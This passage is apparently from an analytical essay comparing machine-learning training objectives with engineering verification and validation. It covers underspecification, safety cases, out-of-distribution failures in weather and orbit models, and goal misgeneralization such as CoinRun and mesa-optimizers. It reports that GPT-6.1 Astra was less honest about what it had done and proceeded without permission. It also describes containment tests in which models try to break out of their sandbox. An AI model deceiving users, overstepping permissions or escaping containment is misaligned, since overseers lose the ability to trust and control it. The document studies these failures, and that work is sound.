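That result passes even though it predicts −1 for a box at 1 degree. The result from any other starting point also passes, because any run that follows the procedure satisfies the enlarged specification by definition. A tester can check only whether the run followed the procedure, by repeating it and comparing the weights. An engineer could do the same with the rod by defining the governing equations as the program together with its grid. The printed temperature of 1.00827 would then be exactly right,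 and so would the output of the faulty program that averaged the heater over neighboring points.

Checking reproducibility is still worthwhile because it can reveal a corrupted run, an altered dataset, or an undocumented detail like the nine that Engstrom and colleagues found in the PPO program. But successfully repeating the run gives the courier no reason to think she has the model she wanted.

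The reply becomes stronger if the specification describes the result instead of the procedure. If it asks for "the zero-loss weights with the smallest sum of squares", a tester can work out by algebra that these are (0.5, 0.5) and compare them with what training returned. For separable data, Soudry and colleagues' theorem allows a similar test. The tester can compute the maximum-margin direction with different software and check that long training approaches it. This is much closer to verification as engineers understand it, because the tester has an independent statement of the right answer and can measure the distance from it. But the weights (0.5, 0.5) would pass the first test and still predict 0 degrees for the frosty evening, when the box is at 1. The courier would still have to ask whether small weights were what she wanted. For a large language model, developers have no such description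 to compare the result with.

Another possibility is to leave the seed out and specify a population of models, of which McCoy's 100 are a sample. Developers could then make claims about the procedure, such as that nine in ten of its models pass a certain test. This would suit what Grote and colleagues describe as computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a model's outputs if, among other safeguards, it has a history of correct ones. But the BERT experiment shows that if developers retrain a model that has done well for years, its successor may have the same test accuracy and still behave differently on the sentences that matter.

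### Arguing that training will produce the wanted model

Neither a low loss nor a faithful rerun shows that training produced the model the developers wanted, so they need a separate argument that their procedure produces it. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers state such arguments explicitly, and called them *training stories*. A training story must describe the model the developers want and explain why they expect their particular procedure to produce it.

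The courier wants a model that ignores the outside thermometer. If she starts training at (0, 0) and uses only open-lid records, she can prove that she will get a different model. If she adds a closed-lid record in which the thermometer readings differ, she can easily prove that training will give her the model she wants, (1, 0). Only that model has zero loss, the loss has no other low point, and gradient descent with small enough steps will reach it.

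McCoy and colleagues trained all their BERT models on MNLI, and many still learned the word-overlap shortcut, so MNLI's sentences are not varied enough to force a model to learn grammar. A developer could instead train many copies and keep the one that does best on HANS. The chosen model would do better on the kinds of sentence in HANS, but this selection amounts to adding HANS to the objective, and the model could still be wrong about sentences that neither MNLI nor HANS contains.

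Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written a related kind of argument called a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to deploy and also safe enough to develop, which includes training.

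OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such a case would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

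According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up the training tasks so that they do not reward cheating, adjust the automatic graders to penalize it, and keep the graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. They should also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run.
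- **Containment.** Developers should have models from the training run try to break out of their restricted environment, fix the gaps they find, and store records of the models' actions where no one can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Only the alignment measures affect which model training produces. Removing tasks that reward cheating makes it less likely that a cheating model will score as well as an honest one. Containment and monitoring are meant to limit the harm from whichever model training produces. A safety case can therefore succeed where a training story fails, because its conclusion is that the risk is acceptable. A well-contained model may pose little risk even if nobody knows what it has learned.

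The alignment part of the case depends heavily on tests of earlier or smaller models. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. This precaution is sensible, but the BERT results are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Those models had the same size, data and objective, yet good behavior in one was a poor guide to good behavior in another.

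Good test results for one model don't guarantee good results for its successor either. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's alignment tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The two models may have differed in much more than their random seed, so the comparison doesn't test underspecification, but it does show why OpenAI needs new evidence for each model.

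By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxing. It thinks the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

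## Why the correspondence fails outside the training distribution

A governing equation applies at every point of its domain, under whatever boundary conditions an engineer specifies. A training objective is an average over one distribution, so it doesn't constrain the model's output on inputs that this distribution never produces. People often use learned models on such inputs, and for those the objective is no longer comparable to a governing equation.

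### A requirement at every point and an average

The rod equation must hold at every x between 0 and 1. If a smooth temperature curve is correct on the left half of the rod and wrong on the right half, it violates the equation somewhere on the right half, and checking there will expose the error. The equation also covers rods nobody has measured. Warming the two ends to 10 and 20 degrees changes the solution to sin(πx) + 10 + 10x. An engineer can run the same program with the new end temperatures and estimate its error by refining the grid, as before.

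The courier's expected loss works differently. Grouping her trips by length gives

R = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x),

where p(x) is the probability of a trip of x km and ℓ(x) is the model's average squared error on such trips. If her trips are never longer than 3 km, then p(60) is zero, and the formula multiplies the error on a 60 km ride by zero. A model that predicts 4 minutes per kilometer up to 3 km, and zero minutes for anything longer, has exactly the same expected loss as one that predicts 4 minutes per kilometer throughout.

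Rare inputs add very little to the expected loss. If one trip in a million is a 60 km ride and the model is wrong about it by an hour, the ride adds 3,600/1,000,000, or 0.0036. This is negligible next to the expected loss of 1.333 for w = 4.

The courier's model still predicts four hours for the long ride, but her objective contains no requirement that this prediction could meet or violate.

### Unknown answers and untrained answers

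Sometimes the objective can't be computed on a new input because nobody knows the right answer, as with the courier's 60 km ride. Weather forecasters likewise can't score a forecast until the day it covers.

In other cases the objective has a value on the new input, but training never optimized it there. For example, a network might learn to sort lists of up to ten numbers and then be given a list of 1,000. A short program can check whether the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The network may fail badly, but its developers can find that out before anyone relies on it. They can add long lists to the training data, and once the network is in use they can discard any output that fails the check. A physics-informed network can also be checked on new inputs, because its residual can be computed without measured answers.

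Developers can make progress on the sorting network by using more computing time, but the courier needs new evidence about the right answers, either from measurements or from a theory she has reason to trust on long rides.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Statistical learning theory provides no guarantee for a model used on a different distribution from the one it trained on, as Grote and colleagues point out. To get one, we have to assume something about how the two distributions are related. A well-known bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his colleagues makes these assumptions explicit. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, it is

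ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ.

Here ε_S(h) is the probability that the classifier h gives a wrong answer on the *source* distribution, where it trained, and ε_T(h) is the same probability on the *target* distribution, where people will use it. The divergence d compares the two distributions through pairs of classifiers that the architecture can represent. Each pair disagrees with some frequency on source inputs and some frequency on target inputs, and d is the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the architecture can achieve.

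The proof is short. Let g be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(g) plus the frequency of their disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most with probability ε_S(h) + ε_S(g).

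Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + d + [ε_S(g) + ε_T(g)], and the bracket is λ.

For the network that learned "or" instead of "exclusive or", the three training cases were equally likely. Suppose that in use, both inputs are 1 a tenth of the time, and the other three cases share the rest equally. The "or" network's source error is zero, and λ is zero because the "exclusive or" network is right in all four cases. The two networks never disagree on the source and disagree a tenth of the time on the target. No pair of networks has a larger difference between those two rates, so d is 0.1. The bound is therefore 10%, which is the "or" network's actual error. The bound is also 10% for the "exclusive or" network, which makes no mistakes, because the two networks have the same source error and no other term depends on which of them training returned.

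Developers can estimate the source error from a test set. To estimate d, they need inputs from the target distribution but not the correct answers. With a large network they cannot search every pair of classifiers, so they might train another model to tell source inputs from target inputs and use its accuracy as a rough guide to d. Even this is impossible if the new conditions have not yet occurred. Using a model can also create the new conditions. In an example from Grote and colleagues, officials use epidemic models to decide when to end lockdowns, and their decisions then change the epidemic.

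The joint error λ is the hardest term to obtain because it depends on the right answers in the new conditions. Grote and colleagues mention that the virus behind COVID-19 mutated so that many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. If later patients had reported exactly the same mix of symptoms as earlier ones, d would be zero, but a model trained on the early cases could still be wrong about the later ones, and only λ would account for the error. The error bound for physics-informed networks also contained an unknown constant, but mathematicians can sometimes derive that constant from the equation, whereas nobody can derive λ from a training objective.

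### Forecasting cyclones absent from the training data

Weather forecasting is a good test case because physics-based and learned models perform the same task. The learned models are trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately removed the strongest storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then takes its own output as the next input. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights. Then they tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. (The lower the air pressure at its center, the stronger the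 cyclone. Category 5 here meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the samples with strong cyclones were those with a tropical pressure below 988.)

| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but consistently too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with a strong tropical cyclone, also a quarter | Much too weak |
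| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples with strong cyclones in the western Pacific | In the western Pacific, much better than with no strong cyclones, but mostly worse than Full |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In the North Atlantic, much better than with no strong cyclones, but worse than Full |

The results from the random set show that too little data doesn't explain the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5. None of the forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones gave a realistic Category 5 storm. These networks started from a storm stronger than any in their training data and predicted that it would weaken toward the strengths they had trained on, then recover slowly. The pressure stayed above 980 hPa except in a few forecasts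 that reached 970 hPa, and only because the simulated weather had become unstable and was about to blow up.

An average score would not have shown any of this, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

Encouragingly, networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones forecast that all the tested storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had learned from strong storms elsewhere in the tropics, even though their inputs implicitly contain the location. Training examples with low pressure were not enough on their own. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained storms with equally low pressures at higher latitudes, but those storms draw their energy from a different process, and their pressure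 and wind are much less closely related. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network can generalize to storms with similar dynamics in another place.

They also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law, the balance between the pressure pulling air inward and the forces pushing it outward. Within about 200 km of the storm's center, neither the networks trained on the full data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance. The networks trained on the full data therefore probably did not succeed by learning the law.

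### Record heat and newer models

Newer models do better than FourCastNet, an early one, but the first large test on record-breaking weather seemed to confirm the cyclone result. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European weather center ECMWF. The learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin of the record. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on extrapolation.

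Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that the training objective alone could produce this result. Suppose that tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 41. A model trained on squared error should predict the mean, 40, because that minimizes its expected loss. It will never forecast a record, and its forecast will be 2 degrees too low on the days that break the record. If we test it only on those days, it will seem unable to extrapolate. A fairer test would use probability forecasts and count false alarms as well as missed records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also finds that the ranking of learned and physics-based models depends strongly on the score used.

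Some newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts, and some are trained on a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the new records set over land in 2022. The learned models were better on heat and cold at almost every lead time from two to ten days. As the threshold moved further beyond the old record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

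*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, but only 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from the learned model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. On a score that penalizes both kinds of mistake, three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble, and the corrected ensemble was 14% better than the uncorrected one.

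These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical records. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, though. A temperature of 40 degrees broke the record in London in 2022, but it is ordinary in Baghdad, and the models trained on weather from both. Neither study removed the hottest weather everywhere from the training data, as Sun and colleagues removed the strongest cyclones. The likeliest explanation for both results seems to be that learned models can use what they learned from similar weather elsewhere, and do badly when there was none. (Wessel and colleagues also defined a record by the years up to 2017, while WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021, so some of their records may have had local precedents in training. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by counting records up to 2021.)

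Cyclones remain a weak point even when the training data include strong ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate peak winds up to intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. The winds in the learned forecasts stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data.

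### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Nobody can write down the complete rule that a perfect weather model should learn, but for planets we have a very good one in Newton's law of gravity. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned this law.

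Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, on this data to predict each next position. Its predictions for solar systems that were not in the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The team then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. Its predicted forces were poor, although this small amount of training should have been enough if the network had organized its knowledge around masses, distances and forces. The researchers applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not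 contain the distance. When they gave a second model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, then trained one further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors, but even then their legal moves frequently matched those of the real board. The original objective only required the network to predict moves, and different boards can allow the same moves.

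The force experiment tests what a network can reuse for a new task, so it does not show that the network would predict orbits badly under new conditions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what such a network might have learned instead. They found that dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins had left the original network with a poor map of which positions were close together, so they used continuous coordinates. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use.

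Two past positions are enough to apply Newton's law. With the sun at the origin and a short time step Δt,

(r_next − 2·r_now + r_before) / Δt² ≈ −GM · r_now / |r_now|³,

where r is the planet's position, M is the mass of the sun and G is the gravitational constant. The left side is the same central difference that the rod program used. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could read the force from its internal activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, that fell to about 0.9, but they could now read off the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. This network seems to have worked like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve.

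The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. But a comet moving fast enough to escape the sun does not follow an ellipse, though Newton's law still applies to it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better in such cases, but they did not test this.

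Researchers can also build more of the physics in from the start. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network that learned from the observed motions of the sun, planets and moons. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's formula for gravity from the network, but only because the researchers had already built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the force is the same in every direction.

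### Simulations also fail in new conditions

One could object that equations do not guarantee accuracy in new conditions either. Weather and climate simulations contain *parametrizations*, simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation that are too small for the simulation's grid to resolve, and modelers tune these formulas to past observations. A turbulence model accurate to within 10% on the flows used to calibrate it could be wrong by 50% behind a shock wave. The equations themselves can also be wrong. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's law of gravitation predicts.

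The objection is correct about accuracy, and the record heat of 2022 supports it. The learned models gave better forecasts than the physics-based ensemble, even though the ensemble solves equations of motion that, as Van Velthoven and colleagues put it, have "no special boundary at a historical record". An equation that applies under all conditions is therefore not necessarily accurate under all of them.

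Governing equations still make it easier to find out what went wrong when a prediction fails. Astronomers could check their calculations for Mercury closely enough to show that Newton's law really did predict a different orbit from the one they observed. They then had to look for an unseen planet or a better law, and Einstein supplied the law. Similarly, an engineer simulating a new kind of flow can refine the grid and estimate how much of the error comes from the numerical method, even if no one has measured such a flow. When the networks trained without strong cyclones got Hurricane Lee wrong, researchers had no corresponding calculation to check. The networks had done well on their training objective, but it did not determine what they should predict for a storm like Lee.

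This advantage is a matter of degree. A parametrization tuned to past weather is in effect a small learned model inside the simulation, and it has the same problem under new conditions. But the equations around it still enforce laws such as the conservation of mass, and modelers know which part they tuned. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating the extrapolation error of models that combine reliable equations with less reliable components. They think reliable methods for estimating this error in purely learned models still need significant research.

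Learned weather models also depend on physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models are used to make the reconstructions that learned models train on, and generally supply the starting conditions for each forecast. If the physics-based models got worse, so would the data that learned models are trained on and start from.

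### Objectives that anticipate a change

If the trouble is that the objective averages over one distribution, developers could write an objective that covers several. *Worst-case training*, also known as distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average with the largest loss in a set of groups that the designer chooses:

minimize over w: max { R₁(w), R₂(w), …, R_k(w) }.

Suppose all of the courier's trips are 1 km long. Nine in ten are in town and take 4 minutes, and the rest are in the hills and take 8. The ordinary average loss is lowest at w = 4.4, which is wrong by 0.4 minutes in town and 3.6 in the hills. The worst-case objective is lowest at w = 6, which is wrong by 2 minutes in both. The courier gets better predictions in the hills but worse ones in town, and her average loss rises from 1.44 to 4. If she then has to cross a mountain pass at 15 minutes per kilometer, the new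 model is still wrong by 9 minutes. She could have included the pass as a third group, but only if she had thought of it and had some idea of how long it takes.

*Invariance training* uses data from several environments and favors patterns that hold in all of them. Grote and colleagues mention image classifiers that diagnose disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. If the training images came from two hospitals that annotate differently, an invariance objective would penalize a network for relying on the annotations. But when both hospitals annotate the same way, the pattern holds in both, and the objective doesn't penalize it. The courier with two thermometers would have the same problem if the lid were open in all of her environments.

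Game-theoretic and causal methods for handling changes in distribution both need a correct assumption about which changes to expect. Grote and colleagues note that these methods are proven to work only under stylized conditions, and that in practice developers rely on trial and error.

A simpler way to widen the training distribution is to add random noise to the inputs. When Liu and colleagues trained their orbit network without noise, small errors built up as it took its own outputs as inputs, and it often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. A moderate amount of noise during training made the orbits much more accurate, but too much made them worse. Sun and colleagues also found noise essential for keeping their cyclone forecasts stable. But they added it to all 25 networks, and those trained without strong cyclones still failed. The noise prepared the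 networks for the small errors in familiar weather that the researchers had anticipated, but it gave them no examples of strong cyclones.

Sun and colleagues expect that giving rare events more weight in the loss will help with rare storms that are in the training data, but a storm that is absent contributes nothing to the loss whatever its weight. Changing the training objective from squared error to probabilities has stronger support from forecasts of record heat, although the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways.

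Another approach is to impose the change from outside. Learned weather models that start in a warmer climate tend to drift back toward the climate of their training data, according to *WIND* (2026). The paper describes a model that counteracts this drift by holding the global average at a chosen level while leaving local weather free to vary. The model's simulated climate stayed warm, but the researchers had to supply the amount of warming themselves, and they acknowledge that a uniform shift simplifies how the climate would really change.

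For cyclones, Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to simulate very strong storms with a physics-based or theoretical model and add them to the training data. The objective would then cover such storms, but their target values would come from governing equations, so a learned model could reproduce any errors in those equations.

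## Outer misspecification and inner misgeneralization compared with validation and verification

Outer misspecification occurs when a model's training objective rewards the wrong thing. Inner misgeneralization occurs when the objective is correct on all the training data but the model learns something that differs from the designers' intent elsewhere, like the network that learned "or" from three of the four cases of "exclusive or". Outer misspecification corresponds to a failed validation, because the designers chose the wrong objective. Inner misgeneralization does not correspond to a failed verification, although it can look as if training did not deliver what the objective called for.

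### Base objectives and learned objectives

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined outer and inner alignment while studying the possibility that a trained network itself runs a search. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through options, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

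Most trained networks may not be optimizers themselves. But if training produced a network that compares plans and picks the best, the training process and the network would both be optimizers, each with its own objective. Programmers write the *base objective*, which training uses to choose the weights. The network would rank its plans by a *mesa-objective* (from a Greek word for "below"), which nobody wrote. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

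Their example is a program that earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so a program that seeks red things scores just as well as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the program that seeks red things would skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the requirement that the network runs a search. They use three objectives distinguished earlier by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind:

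- The *ideal objective* describes the behavior that the designers wish for.
- The *design objective* is the blueprint they actually use to build the system.
- The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does.

An outer failure is a mismatch between the wishes and the blueprint, and an inner failure is one between the blueprint and the behavior. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses nearly the same three levels.

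Two other names are also common. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a student might copy someone else's homework to get a good mark. *Goal misgeneralization* is the inner failure, and Google DeepMind (2022) stresses that it can happen even when the specification is correct.

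Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization by behavior alone. A program misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment while still acting capably, as if it were optimizing some other reward. To make "as if" precise, they compare how probable the program's path is under two mixtures, one of agents that pursue various rewards and one of fixed policies that pursue none. The program counts as goal-directed if its path is on average more probable under the first.

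Shah and colleagues extend the definition of goal misgeneralization to any learning system and add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. In one of their examples, a program had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the program followed that one too and kept losing points, although its inputs included the points. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization. The second is a loss of capability, and it did less damage because the program lost no points by standing still.

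People sometimes mix these definitions. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) introduces inner alignment broadly, as whether a system robustly fulfills the objective it was given, and then defines it more narrowly in terms of a mesa-objective. The program that got stuck also has an inner failure under the broad definition. Even the program that followed the wrong bot has one under the narrow definition only if it runs a search.

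### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen, using PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues had examined. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The levels were generated automatically and varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

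The networks learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random accessible places in new levels. The character still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Follow-up experiments suggested that "move right" described its goal better than "move to the wall".

Even a player that cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers worked out how often such a player would miss it. The trained networks missed it less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on their behavior.

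A network can learn to go right even when only the coin earns points. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal is often easier to learn because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent guidance. Moving right is useful at almost every step, while the coin's position affects the score only at the end of a level.

They also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels were like this, the networks went for the coin far more often in the test, and higher percentages improved the result further.

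A little arithmetic shows why this is surprising. Suppose that a fraction q of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and that a character which always runs right hits the coin by accident in a fraction a of them. If it never dies, its average score is

J = 10 · (1 − q + q·a).

With q = 0, it scores 10, the same as a character that goes for the coin. With q = 0.02 and, say, a = 0.3, it scores 9.86, which is only 0.14 points lower. If a training run ended with an average of 9.86, its developers might well assume that the character had fallen into a few pits.

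Variation of the wrong kind helps much less. In one maze game, a mouse earned points for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and afterward the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for that part of the maze was still a good way to start.

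In another maze experiment, a network was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the network went to the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because one cannot tell from the training data whether the designers cared about the color or the shape. Langosco and colleagues say only that it is goal misgeneralization *if* the designers wanted lines.

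### Which failures would a verification catch?

CoinRun can be varied to cover most combinations of a right or wrong objective and a good or bad optimizer. The "loophole" in the table is an imaginary extra rule that gives a point every time the character bumps into a certain block, with no limit on the total. Langosco and colleagues ran only the versions with the coin at the wall and with some coins placed at random.

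| Case | Objective | Optimum | Training levels | Levels with a moved coin | Counterpart in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops much too early | Right | Missed | Often dies or gets stuck | Often dies or gets stuck | Failed verification |
| Loophole, long training | Wrong | Reached | Bumps the block forever | Bumps the block forever | Failed validation |
| Loophole, training too short to find it | Wrong | Missed | Gets the coin | Depends on what it learned | Two errors that cancel |
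| Coin always at the wall | Right | Reached | Gets the coin | Runs past it | Several exact solutions |
| Seeks the coin anywhere but sometimes falls | Right | Narrowly missed | Usually gets the coin | Usually gets the coin | Small numerical error |
| Some coins placed at random | Right | Nearly reached | Gets the coin | Mostly gets the coin | Both checks pass |

The loophole with long training fits the comparison well. Training optimized the objective as written, so the designers need a different objective, just as an engineer whose accurate solution disagrees with a real rod needs a different equation. However, the engineer compares the equation with an existing rod, while the designers compare the objective with what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giuseppe Primiero argues that many simulations built from interacting agents also have no real system to be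 compared with, so validating them has to mean comparing them with an intended one.

The fixed coin is a counterexample to the other half of the comparison, which treats inner misgeneralization as a verification failure. A perfect optimizer could have produced the character that runs past the coin, since always running right earns the maximum score on the training levels. As with the "or" network, a tester who checked the code and the optimization error would find nothing wrong. The closest equivalent in a simulation is the rod without its boundary conditions. That problem is ill-posed, so an engineer would not blame the solver.

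A measure of how well training optimized the objective can rank the wrong model higher. The designers want the character that seeks the coin anywhere, but because it sometimes falls, it has a lower training score than the one that always runs right. When 2% of the coins move, seeking the coin becomes the best strategy, but a tester who accepted any score within 2% of the maximum would still pass the character that only runs right. Similarly, when an equation has a weak stability estimate, the error can be large even if the residual is small.

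If inner misgeneralization has to be classed under either verification or validation, validation fits better. Testing the finished model in new conditions, with the coin moved, exposed the fault, and engineers run the same kind of test when they compare a simulation with an experiment. But a failed test would normally lead an engineer to re-examine the equations, whereas here the training levels needed correction and the reward did not.

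Different parts of a model can also learn different objectives. PPO trains one part of the network to choose moves and another to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the part that chooses moves had learned to rely on a direction instead of the coin, while the part that estimates reward relied on a location.

### Was the objective merely incomplete?

A skeptic could say that every case of inner misgeneralization is a case of outer misspecification. In CoinRun, the designers wanted a character that finds coins anywhere, but they optimized an average over levels with the coin at the wall. If the training distribution is part of the objective, as it is in the comparison with governing equations, the objective was incomplete, and a complete one would have included levels with the coin in other places.

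Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, in which some of the training feedback was incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, in which all of it was correct but consistent with more than one goal. The designers of CoinRun would not take back any of the rewards, since each went to a character that had reached the coin, but with the loophole they would want to take back every point given for bumping the block.

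In principle, we can tell the two failures apart by checking the training record. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralization if training contained so few harmful questions that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues therefore do not decide which failure it was.

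A written objective affects the model only through the rewards it produces during training. Suppose one reward program for CoinRun gives 10 points for touching the coin, and another gives 10 points for reaching the wall beside it. If both give the points at the same moment in every training level, two runs with the same random seed will produce identical networks. By the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, a tendency to run right would be an inner failure under the first program and an outer failure under the second. The feedback criterion classifies it as the same failure under both, which seems better because the networks are identical. The difference between the programs would matter if training continued on levels with moved coins, because only the first program would then correct the network.

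An engineer can solve the rod equation again for new end temperatures, but training only adjusts the network based on the scores, without ever giving it the rule "10 points for touching the coin".

The skeptic is right that more varied training would have prevented the CoinRun failure, as Shah and colleagues confirmed. But calling the objective incomplete does not tell designers what to add, and any training distribution will leave many features fixed. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training, so the assistant might go on booking restaurants when she wanted video calls.

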